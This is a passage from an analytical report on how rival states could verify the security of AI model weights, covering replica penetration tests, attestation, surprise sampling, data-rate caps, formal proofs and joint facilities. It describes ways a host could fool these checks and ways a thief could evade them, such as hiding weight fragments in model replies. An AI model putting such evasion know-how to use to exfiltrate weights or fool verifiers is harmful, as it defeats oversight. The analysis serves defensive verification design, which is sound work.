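The 60% is an assumption, but a figure like it could easily arise. Suppose half of all access paths run through hardware and software, and the other half through people, suppliers and daily habits. If the copy reproduces 90% of the first half and 30% of the second, it reproduces 60% overall.

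People are the hardest part to copy. The host can't put its real staff in the replica without showing them to the rival. Stand-ins don't have the real staff's debts or grudges, which a spy could exploit, and they know they are in a test. Bad habits also take time to form. The Pentagon operators who ignored a warning light because it was always red had presumably seen it that way for months, while a crew new to the replica would still pay attention when a light came on.

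Suppliers cause a similar problem. A live site depends on a cleaning company, a chip maker, and perhaps a contractor with a remote login to the cooling system, and few of these firms would also serve a replica due for demolition. If a spy has tampered with one shipment of parts, a replica that the host builds from later deliveries will not contain the flaw.

Live systems also drift from their design. An engineer opens a connection for a weekend and forgets to close it, or saves a spare copy of the weights on a machine that nobody has listed. A host that builds a replica from its records will leave out flaws like these, which aren't in the records. The rival would therefore learn little more about them by attacking the replica than by auditing the host's documents.

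A replica much smaller than the live site can also miss mistakes. Suppose each rack of servers has a 1% chance of a mistake that opens a path for attackers. A live site with 500 racks almost certainly has at least one, but a replica with 10 racks has only about a 10% chance of having any. The small zone that stores the master copy of the weights would be much easier to reproduce than the many servers that run the model for customers. The easiest to reproduce would be the purpose-built facility that RAND has described for running finished models, because it has fixed software and few connections.

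Security teams already practise on artificial networks, called cyber ranges, which differ from live networks in the same ways. Nobody does real work on a range, so it has little ordinary traffic for an intruder to hide in and no accumulation of old accounts and temporary fixes. Its designers put most of the flaws there on purpose and know they are exploitable.

Ranges can also contain flaws that nobody intended, as the AgentCyberRange exercises did. A hastily built replica could too, and the rival might then blame the host for a weakness that the live system lacks. Suppose 5 of the 50 secure hosts build replicas with such a flaw, and the team finds 4 of the flaws. That adds 4 false failures to the 24 true ones, so one accusation in seven is wrong. A wrongly accused host could clear itself only by showing the rival that part of the live system.

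All this assumes an honest host. A dishonest one can build the copy with every update installed, no old accounts, strict settings and no spare files, and leave the live system as it is. The copy then has almost none of the attack paths that matter, so a clean result is no evidence that the live system is secure. This deception is easier with a replica than in a live test, where the host would have to tighten the real system, if only temporarily.

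Even an honest host can record everything that happens in the replica, so the rival has the same reason to withhold its best tools as it does in a live test.

### Matching signed configurations

One way to detect a hardened copy is to compare each of its machines with the corresponding live machine. Many ordinary servers have a security chip that allows remote attestation by signing a list of the software that the machine has started. If a live machine and its copy are running the same software with the same settings, their lists match. An information barrier could compare the lists and show the rival only "match" or "no match".

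Some settings, including machine names, network addresses, passwords and keys, have to differ between the replica and the live system, so the two sides would leave them out of the comparison. The comparison would therefore miss an easily guessed password, which a thief could exploit. The host could let the barrier check each live password against agreed rules on length and reuse without revealing the password.

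The signature shows that a genuine chip is running the listed software, but not where the machine is. A dishonest host could keep a third set of machines that run the listed software, as the replica does, and have them sign in place of the live ones. The locked camera posed a similar problem, and both sides put seals on its box to keep anyone from swapping the camera between audits. For AI hardware, inspectors could record each security chip's key and seal the cases when the host installs the live machines. They would have to enter the building at least once, ideally before the weights arrived.

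The replica would stop matching the live system as soon as the host updated only one of them. A host that kept to RAND's deadline for critical updates might have to change the live system several times during a four-week test. The host would have to make every change to both systems at once and tell the testers. Signed lists also cover only the machines that the host has declared, so testers could not use them to find an undeclared server, an extra cable or a guard who lets friends in.

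### Choosing between identical units

The host could build two identical weight stores, and the two sides could then roll dice in front of each other to decide which one the rival attacks and which one goes into service. Because the host wouldn't know in advance which store would be attacked, it couldn't harden only that one, and would have to secure both to be sure the attacked one was secure.

Suppose the host builds ten units, and the rival picks one at random to attack, with an 80% chance of finding a flaw if the unit has one. If the host properly secures four units and saves money on the other six, the rival has a 60% chance of picking a weak unit and a 48% chance of finding the flaw. If the host saves more by neglecting nine, its chance of getting caught rises to 72%.

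A thief, however, needs only one weak unit. If the host neglects just one of the ten, the rival has an 8% chance of finding out. Attacking five of the ten would raise this to 40%, but the host would then have to destroy half of what it built. Random choice is therefore likely to catch a host that cuts corners everywhere but likely to miss a single bad unit.

All the units have to be ready before the dice roll, and the live one must not hold any weights yet, so the method suits a new site much better than one already in use. The host also needs spare units in case the rival finds a flaw. It would have to repair the same flaw in all the other units, which would then differ from the one the rival attacked. The two sides would have to roll again, with the rival attacking a second unit and the host putting a third into service. One round of repairs therefore takes at least three units, and two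 rounds take at least four. This might be affordable for a small weight store, but a host would be unlikely to build a spare data centre full of AI chips only to destroy it.

Of these checks, only testing a replica lets the rival attack the same hardware and software a thief would face. If the two units are identical, the replica has nearly all the hardware and software flaws of the live unit, including a tampered part if both units use parts from the same shipment. The test does not cover the people and the building around the live unit, which also begins to differ from the replica on the day it goes into service.

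### Surprise samples of the live system

To catch drift, inspectors would have to check the live system later, without warning. They could pick machines at random from the host's full list and compare their settings with the copy's. If 5% of the live machines have drifted, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance.

A sample is much worse at finding a single exception. If one of 1,000 machines holds a forgotten copy of the weights, a random sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including it. If that machine isn't on the list, the sample can't include it. Sampling rooms and cables as well as list entries would work better, but inspectors would then see more of the building.

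The inspectors could wait outside while the host's staff brought out the chosen machine, just as the Russian officer brought back the photographs, and then check its seal and its chip's key at the gate. The host would first need a way to remove any weights from the machine without changing its settings. A short deadline, perhaps an hour, would make it harder for the host to clean up the machine before handing it over.

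The Russian sites suggest that hosts are likely to restrict or refuse surprise visits. The Navy accepted a small team that it knew, under rules it controlled, while the 12th Main Directorate kept almost everyone out for years. Even after governments had agreed on access, Russian officials turned away GAO auditors in 2002 and again in 2006 because their names were not on the approved list. An agreement that relies on samples would therefore need to name the inspectors in advance and set consequences for refusing them entry, because a host with a hardened copy could otherwise refuse every time.

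## Other evidence and combined arrangements

Outsiders can check some protections for model weights without attacking anything. For example, a host that refuses surprise visits might still let a rival's inspectors look at one cable. A rival can check the evidence for a few other protections at home. Each kind of evidence covers only part of the system, and penetration testers still have to test the rest.

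### Limits on outgoing data

One of RAND's SL3 options for staff access relies on weights being much larger than most of the results people need from them. Approved researchers can run any code on a secure server that holds the weights. One connection only takes data in, and another sends results out at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte file would take 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years. The same limit applies whether a thief got in with a stolen password, a zero-day or a bribed engineer.

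A thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND warns that a copy with each weight rounded to 4 bits can still perform well, and that a quarter of some models might be enough to be dangerous. It advises developers to assume that a useful copy is at most a tenth the size of the file, and preferably to assume it is smaller still.

| What the thief needs | Size | Time at 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|
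| The whole file | 1 TB | 285 years |
| A tenth of it | 100 GB | 29 years |
| A hundredth of it | 10 GB | 2.9 years |

Even in the last row, the host has time to react. An intruder who stayed for 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage, would take about 1.2 gigabytes.

An inspector needs to check how much data all users together can take out from all copies of the weights, because one researcher's quota alone would make the weights seem safer than they are. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 accounts. A thief who controlled all 50 accounts could take 100 gigabytes in two months and 600 gigabytes in a year, which is 60% of a one-terabyte file. RAND's example of a safe total is less than 1% a year.

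A cap on outgoing data is easy to inspect if the line itself is slow. Inspectors can feed random numbers into the line and measure what comes out, without understanding the software behind it. They must also confirm that there is no second line. A slow line won't work for the copies that serve customers, because 400 kilobytes is only about 65,000 words and a popular chatbot sends out far more than that every second. RAND would have the servers running those copies accept only text and return only the model's output, but a thief who had taken over such a server might hide pieces of the weights in its replies.

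The cap does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and it does not protect an authorised copy in transit to a new data centre. Smaller secrets, such as the model's architecture, would still get out quickly. RAND adds that limiting the rate may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

In the base case, 50 of 100 hosts have an access path. Suppose that at 30 of those 50, every path ends with the weights leaving over the network. A cap on outbound data that always works would close those paths and cut the chance that a host has a path from 50% to 20%. If the cap fails at one host in ten, the chance is 23%. A clean result from a penetration test with a power of 0.8 lowers the chance to 17%, so a rival could get most of the same assurance by inspecting the cap, without its hackers learning how to get in.

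### Machine-checked proofs

A machine-checked proof uses a mathematical model of a program and the computer it runs on to show that the program meets a specification, which states exactly what the program must do. A small program called a proof checker checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an AI system writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the system has to try again. This suits a rival well because it can run the checker on its own machines and ignore who wrote the proof.

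Such proofs used to take experts years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The work began with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to try to make it crash. Claude proved that no input could cause a crash, within certain limits, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

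EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of the proofs. They cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes at 239 points where the tests enter the libraries. They assume that the program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory and runs on a modelled version of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. Within those limits, the proofs' power against a crash is exactly 1, which no fuzz test or red team can achieve. The proofs give no assurance outside those limits, and the libraries may have other bugs.

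RISC-V is easier to model than x86, an older design used in far more machines, but verification of x86 programs has begun to catch up. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents the first published proof that covers everything a Linux process does while it runs a complete x86 program of a certain kind. Both projects work on the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

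The harder problem is deciding what to prove. A program that never crashes would meet Anthropic's specification even if it gave the weights to anyone who asked. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to the specification, the model and the assumptions. In one run they discuss, an Anthropic engineer had Claude write a formal version of one of the company's own programs. This led to 16 corrections, but they say such a run does not yet show whether the code is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about these methods but still isn't reassured to hear that a system is formally verified, because people mean many different things by the phrase.

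RAND's advice on access software gives an example of a specification that only looks safe. A valid proof that no request can return more than one weight would not stop an engineer from running the request a trillion times. The host would have to prove something about all requests together, such as a limit on total output.

The rival also needs to know that the program in the proof is the one the host is running. RAND already recommends that developers at SL3 keep a "gold image", a protected reference copy of all software that matters to the weights, and often compare the working copies with it. The two states could add the proof to that comparison. But the rival would again have to see the host's custom software, unless something like the prototype by Berrang and colleagues eventually lets the host keep it secret.

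If proofs removed the only path at 10 of the 50 hosts that have one, the chance of a path would fall from 50% to 40%. This gain is small, but it lasts longer than a test result because attackers can't later discover a flaw that the proof has ruled out. The evidence expires only when the host changes the program, and an AI system can then try to prove the new version.

### Facilities that both sides check

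The two sides could seal a whole facility that stores weights, not just single machines, if the rival's engineers watched its construction and examined the walls, chips and cables. Researchers who write about verifying AI agreements have similar ideas, but they mostly want to check what the computers are doing and treat theft as a secondary concern.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a two-part scheme for verifying agreements that regulate AI development in data centres. States would install special verification hardware in their data centres. They would also create a mutually verified data centre that can run computations on secret material without revealing it, so that a state could show that a model follows a rule without disclosing the model. Harack and colleagues judge that such agreements are not verifiable today but would be after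 five years of serious effort. They base this on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. The first is security features inside the chips. Two more use devices outside the chips, one to intercept the data that chips exchange and one to measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Some of the analysis would take place on small clusters of computers that both sides can guard.

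The intelligence layer includes cyber intelligence, which the rival's agencies would collect by breaking into the host's networks. This resembles a penetration test, but without permission, an agreed scope or any duty to report. Baker and colleagues list the adversarial nature of cyber intelligence as a drawback. An agreement that relied on this layer would depend on the people most likely to steal the weights.

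The newest proposal comes from American, Chinese and other researchers, in a paper from the Safe AI Forum, a group that works on international cooperation. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which it treats as complementary. Judging by the names, a neutral test is oversight-based, a machine-checked proof is proof-based and a joint building is infrastructure-based. The paper also discusses how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust.

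Other sources also favour combining methods. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists audit trails that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to what a developer has done, and whistleblower protection, and concludes that company self-reporting can't replace outside oversight. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN brief also includes jointly operated data centres. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the newsletter amodo, proposes that states check a narrow set of claims without revealing the weights, the training data or unrelated details of the infrastructure.

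These ideas create two risks when applied to the security of weights. A check at a joint data centre needs the model, so the host would probably have to send a copy to a building whose plans the rival knows in detail. Verification devices in the host's own data centres create a similar risk, because a device that monitors the traffic between chips may also capture parts of the weights. Suppose a well-defended host has a 10% chance of an access path, and a new device has an independent 10% chance of a flaw that opens another. The chance of at least one path rises to 19%, so equipment that both states trust could nearly double the risk that a third state steals the model.

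### Attacking the verification equipment

The proposals differ in how much attention they give to attacks on this equipment, and Baker and colleagues address such attacks most directly. They write that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and that the layers that depend on chips and devices can probably be bypassed until research makes substantial progress. Their list of remaining tasks includes red teaming the proposals, whether by companies, by intelligence agencies or through a public contest, and developing a way to scan a finished chip and check that it matches its published design.

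Harack and colleagues say that every verification tool is imperfect and that states should combine them. In an appendix, they discuss the problem of tests that run in secret, which they call "Who watches the watchers?" Shih and colleagues say in their abstract that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing, but the abstract does not mention attacks. *How to Catch a GPU* assumes that its solutions work, acknowledges that it does not examine active concealment closely, and does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

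Using equipment that needs less trust could reduce the problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) looks for a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides must trust. A full record of outgoing data would also help show that nobody had sent the weights out through the recorded connections.

Rival testing may be more useful here than anywhere else. If the device's design is open to both states, a rival can attack one in a laboratory without learning anything about the host's buildings or staff. The rival also has less reason to hide a leak it finds, because under a mutual agreement both countries use the same device, and staying quiet would leave its own models exposed. It might still hide the leak if it had much less to lose than the other state. It would also have a strong reason to hide a trick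 that made its own data centres look compliant, but the other state would be looking hard for that trick.

### A combined arrangement

The arrangement below is an illustration that puts some of these pieces together with the tests from earlier sections.

1. The two states agree on the scope, the inspectors and the conditions of every test.
2. The host builds a replica of its weight store. Inspectors pick live machines at random and check that they match the replica, with a gold image as the common reference.
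3. The rival's red team attacks the replica and gives its findings to the host.
4. A neutral team tests the live site without seeing those findings.
5. The host repairs what both teams found and destroys the replica, and the neutral team retests the live site.
6. The rival receives a one-word verdict on the live site.

If sampling raises the match between replica and live system to 90%, then in the base case the path appears in the replicas of 45 of the 50 hosts that have one. A team with a power of 0.8 finds it in 36. The other 14 hosts get a clean result, as do the 50 secure hosts. With the replica test alone, the chance that a host with a clean result still has a path is therefore 14 in 64, or about 22%.

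The neutral team has a power of 0.5. If it is as likely to find the paths that the rival missed as any others, it finds 7 of the 14, and the chance falls to 7 in 57, or about 12%. If it misses all the paths that the rival missed, it finds none of the 14 and the chance stays at 22%.

A match of 90% is optimistic, because sampling can't put the real staff and suppliers into the replica. In the earlier example, where the replica reproduced 60% of all paths, identical machines would raise the match only to 65%.

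| Match | Replica test alone | Neutral test added, different misses | Neutral test added, same misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22% | 12% | 22% |
| 65% | 32% | 19% | 32% |

The figures assume that the rival reports honestly. If the match is 90% and the rival hides half of what it finds, the replica test alone leaves a 39% chance of a path for anyone who has only the report. Adding a neutral test with different misses lowers this to 24%, because the neutral team finds some of the paths the rival hid. A 10% chance that the host has captured the neutral team would raise the original 12% only to 13%.

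The delay before the verdict also makes it less reliable. The rival can't distinguish the 57 hosts where nobody found anything from the 7 where the neutral team found a path and the host repaired it. If one repair in five fails or leaves a second path, the chance that a host still has a path is again about 13%. Ordinary changes to a host's systems matter more. If they have a 3% chance each month of opening a new path, a 12% chance that a host has one rises to 20% after three months.

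A cap on outgoing data would improve the result more than another round of testing by similar teams. In the earlier case, the cap closes every path at 30 of the 50 hosts. At the other 20, someone might carry the weights out or use an undeclared copy, and a replica would reproduce few such paths. If the replica has 30% of them, the rival's team finds about 5 and misses 15. If the neutral team then finds half of the rest, which is optimistic for testers who may not bribe anyone, about 8 of the 88 hosts with a clean result would still have a path. This is 9%, compared with 19% for the same two tests without the cap.

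### When two teams miss the same flaws

Of the 14 paths that the rival misses at a match of 90%, five were never in the replica. The neutral team has a fair chance of finding these because it works on the live site. The other nine were in the replica, and one of the best intelligence agencies in the world failed to find them. The neutral team is weaker and probably won't do much better. If it finds half of the five and one in ten of the nine, the chance that a path exists is about 17%. The 12% figure therefore depends on the neutral team being good at finding the paths that the rival missed in the replica.

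Shared tools are a common reason for overlap. Two teams that scan a network with the same program will both miss whatever the program can't recognise. The same is true of AI agents, perhaps more so, since one model may do most of the searching for both teams. Even two different models may have learned from much the same public code and reports of past flaws. If the neutral team ran ten times as many copies of the rival's agent, it would mostly find the same flaws faster.

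The host can also cause overlap. If it gives both teams the same plans and those plans omit a server, both teams will miss it. If the agreement forbids both teams from approaching staff, neither will learn that the night guard can be bribed. Testers who trained at the same agency or spent years working on similar company networks also tend to start in the same places.

The agreement could reduce some of this by requiring the teams to use different AI models, from different countries, and by letting the neutral team map the live site for itself before it reads any plans. The teams could also have different exclusions. For example, the host might forbid the rival to test its suppliers but allow the neutral team to do so.

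The two sides could also measure the overlap before the host destroys the replica. Suppose the host plants 50 flaws in it and lets both teams attack it. The rival finds 40 and the neutral team 25. If their misses are unrelated, both teams should miss about 5 of the same flaws. If their misses overlap completely, both will miss the same 10. If both miss 7, the neutral team found 3 of the 10 that the rival missed, so its power against those flaws is 0.3 instead of 0.5. The chance of a path in the combined arrangement is then about 16%. Planted flaws are often easier to find than real ones, so the overlap on real flaws could be greater.

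The overlap between the teams' real findings is a less reliable guide to how many flaws remain, because the standard estimate assumes that the teams search independently. If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15 and they have 12 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12, or 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so only two seem to be left. Two teams with the same tools will have more findings in common, which lowers the estimate and makes the host look safer even though the second team has added little.

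### What the rival still learns

The combined arrangement keeps the neutral team's findings, the live passwords and the names of the real staff from the rival, unless someone on the neutral team talks. The rival still learns a good deal:

- the design and settings of everything in the replica
- which of its own exploits worked on the replica, and which defences stopped it
- how quickly the stand-in staff noticed it, which gives a rough idea of the real detection time
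- the list of live machines from which the inspectors drew their sample, unless a neutral party holds it
- the size of the cap, and so how long a theft over the network would take
- the code of any program whose proof it checks
- the final verdict

A thief could use several of these pieces of evidence together. A rival that knew the size of the cap would look for a disk to carry out instead of wasting years on a theft over the network, and it would use the list of machines to decide where to start. The host could withhold the list and have a neutral party draw the sample, but the rival would then have to trust that party to draw from every machine that holds the weights.
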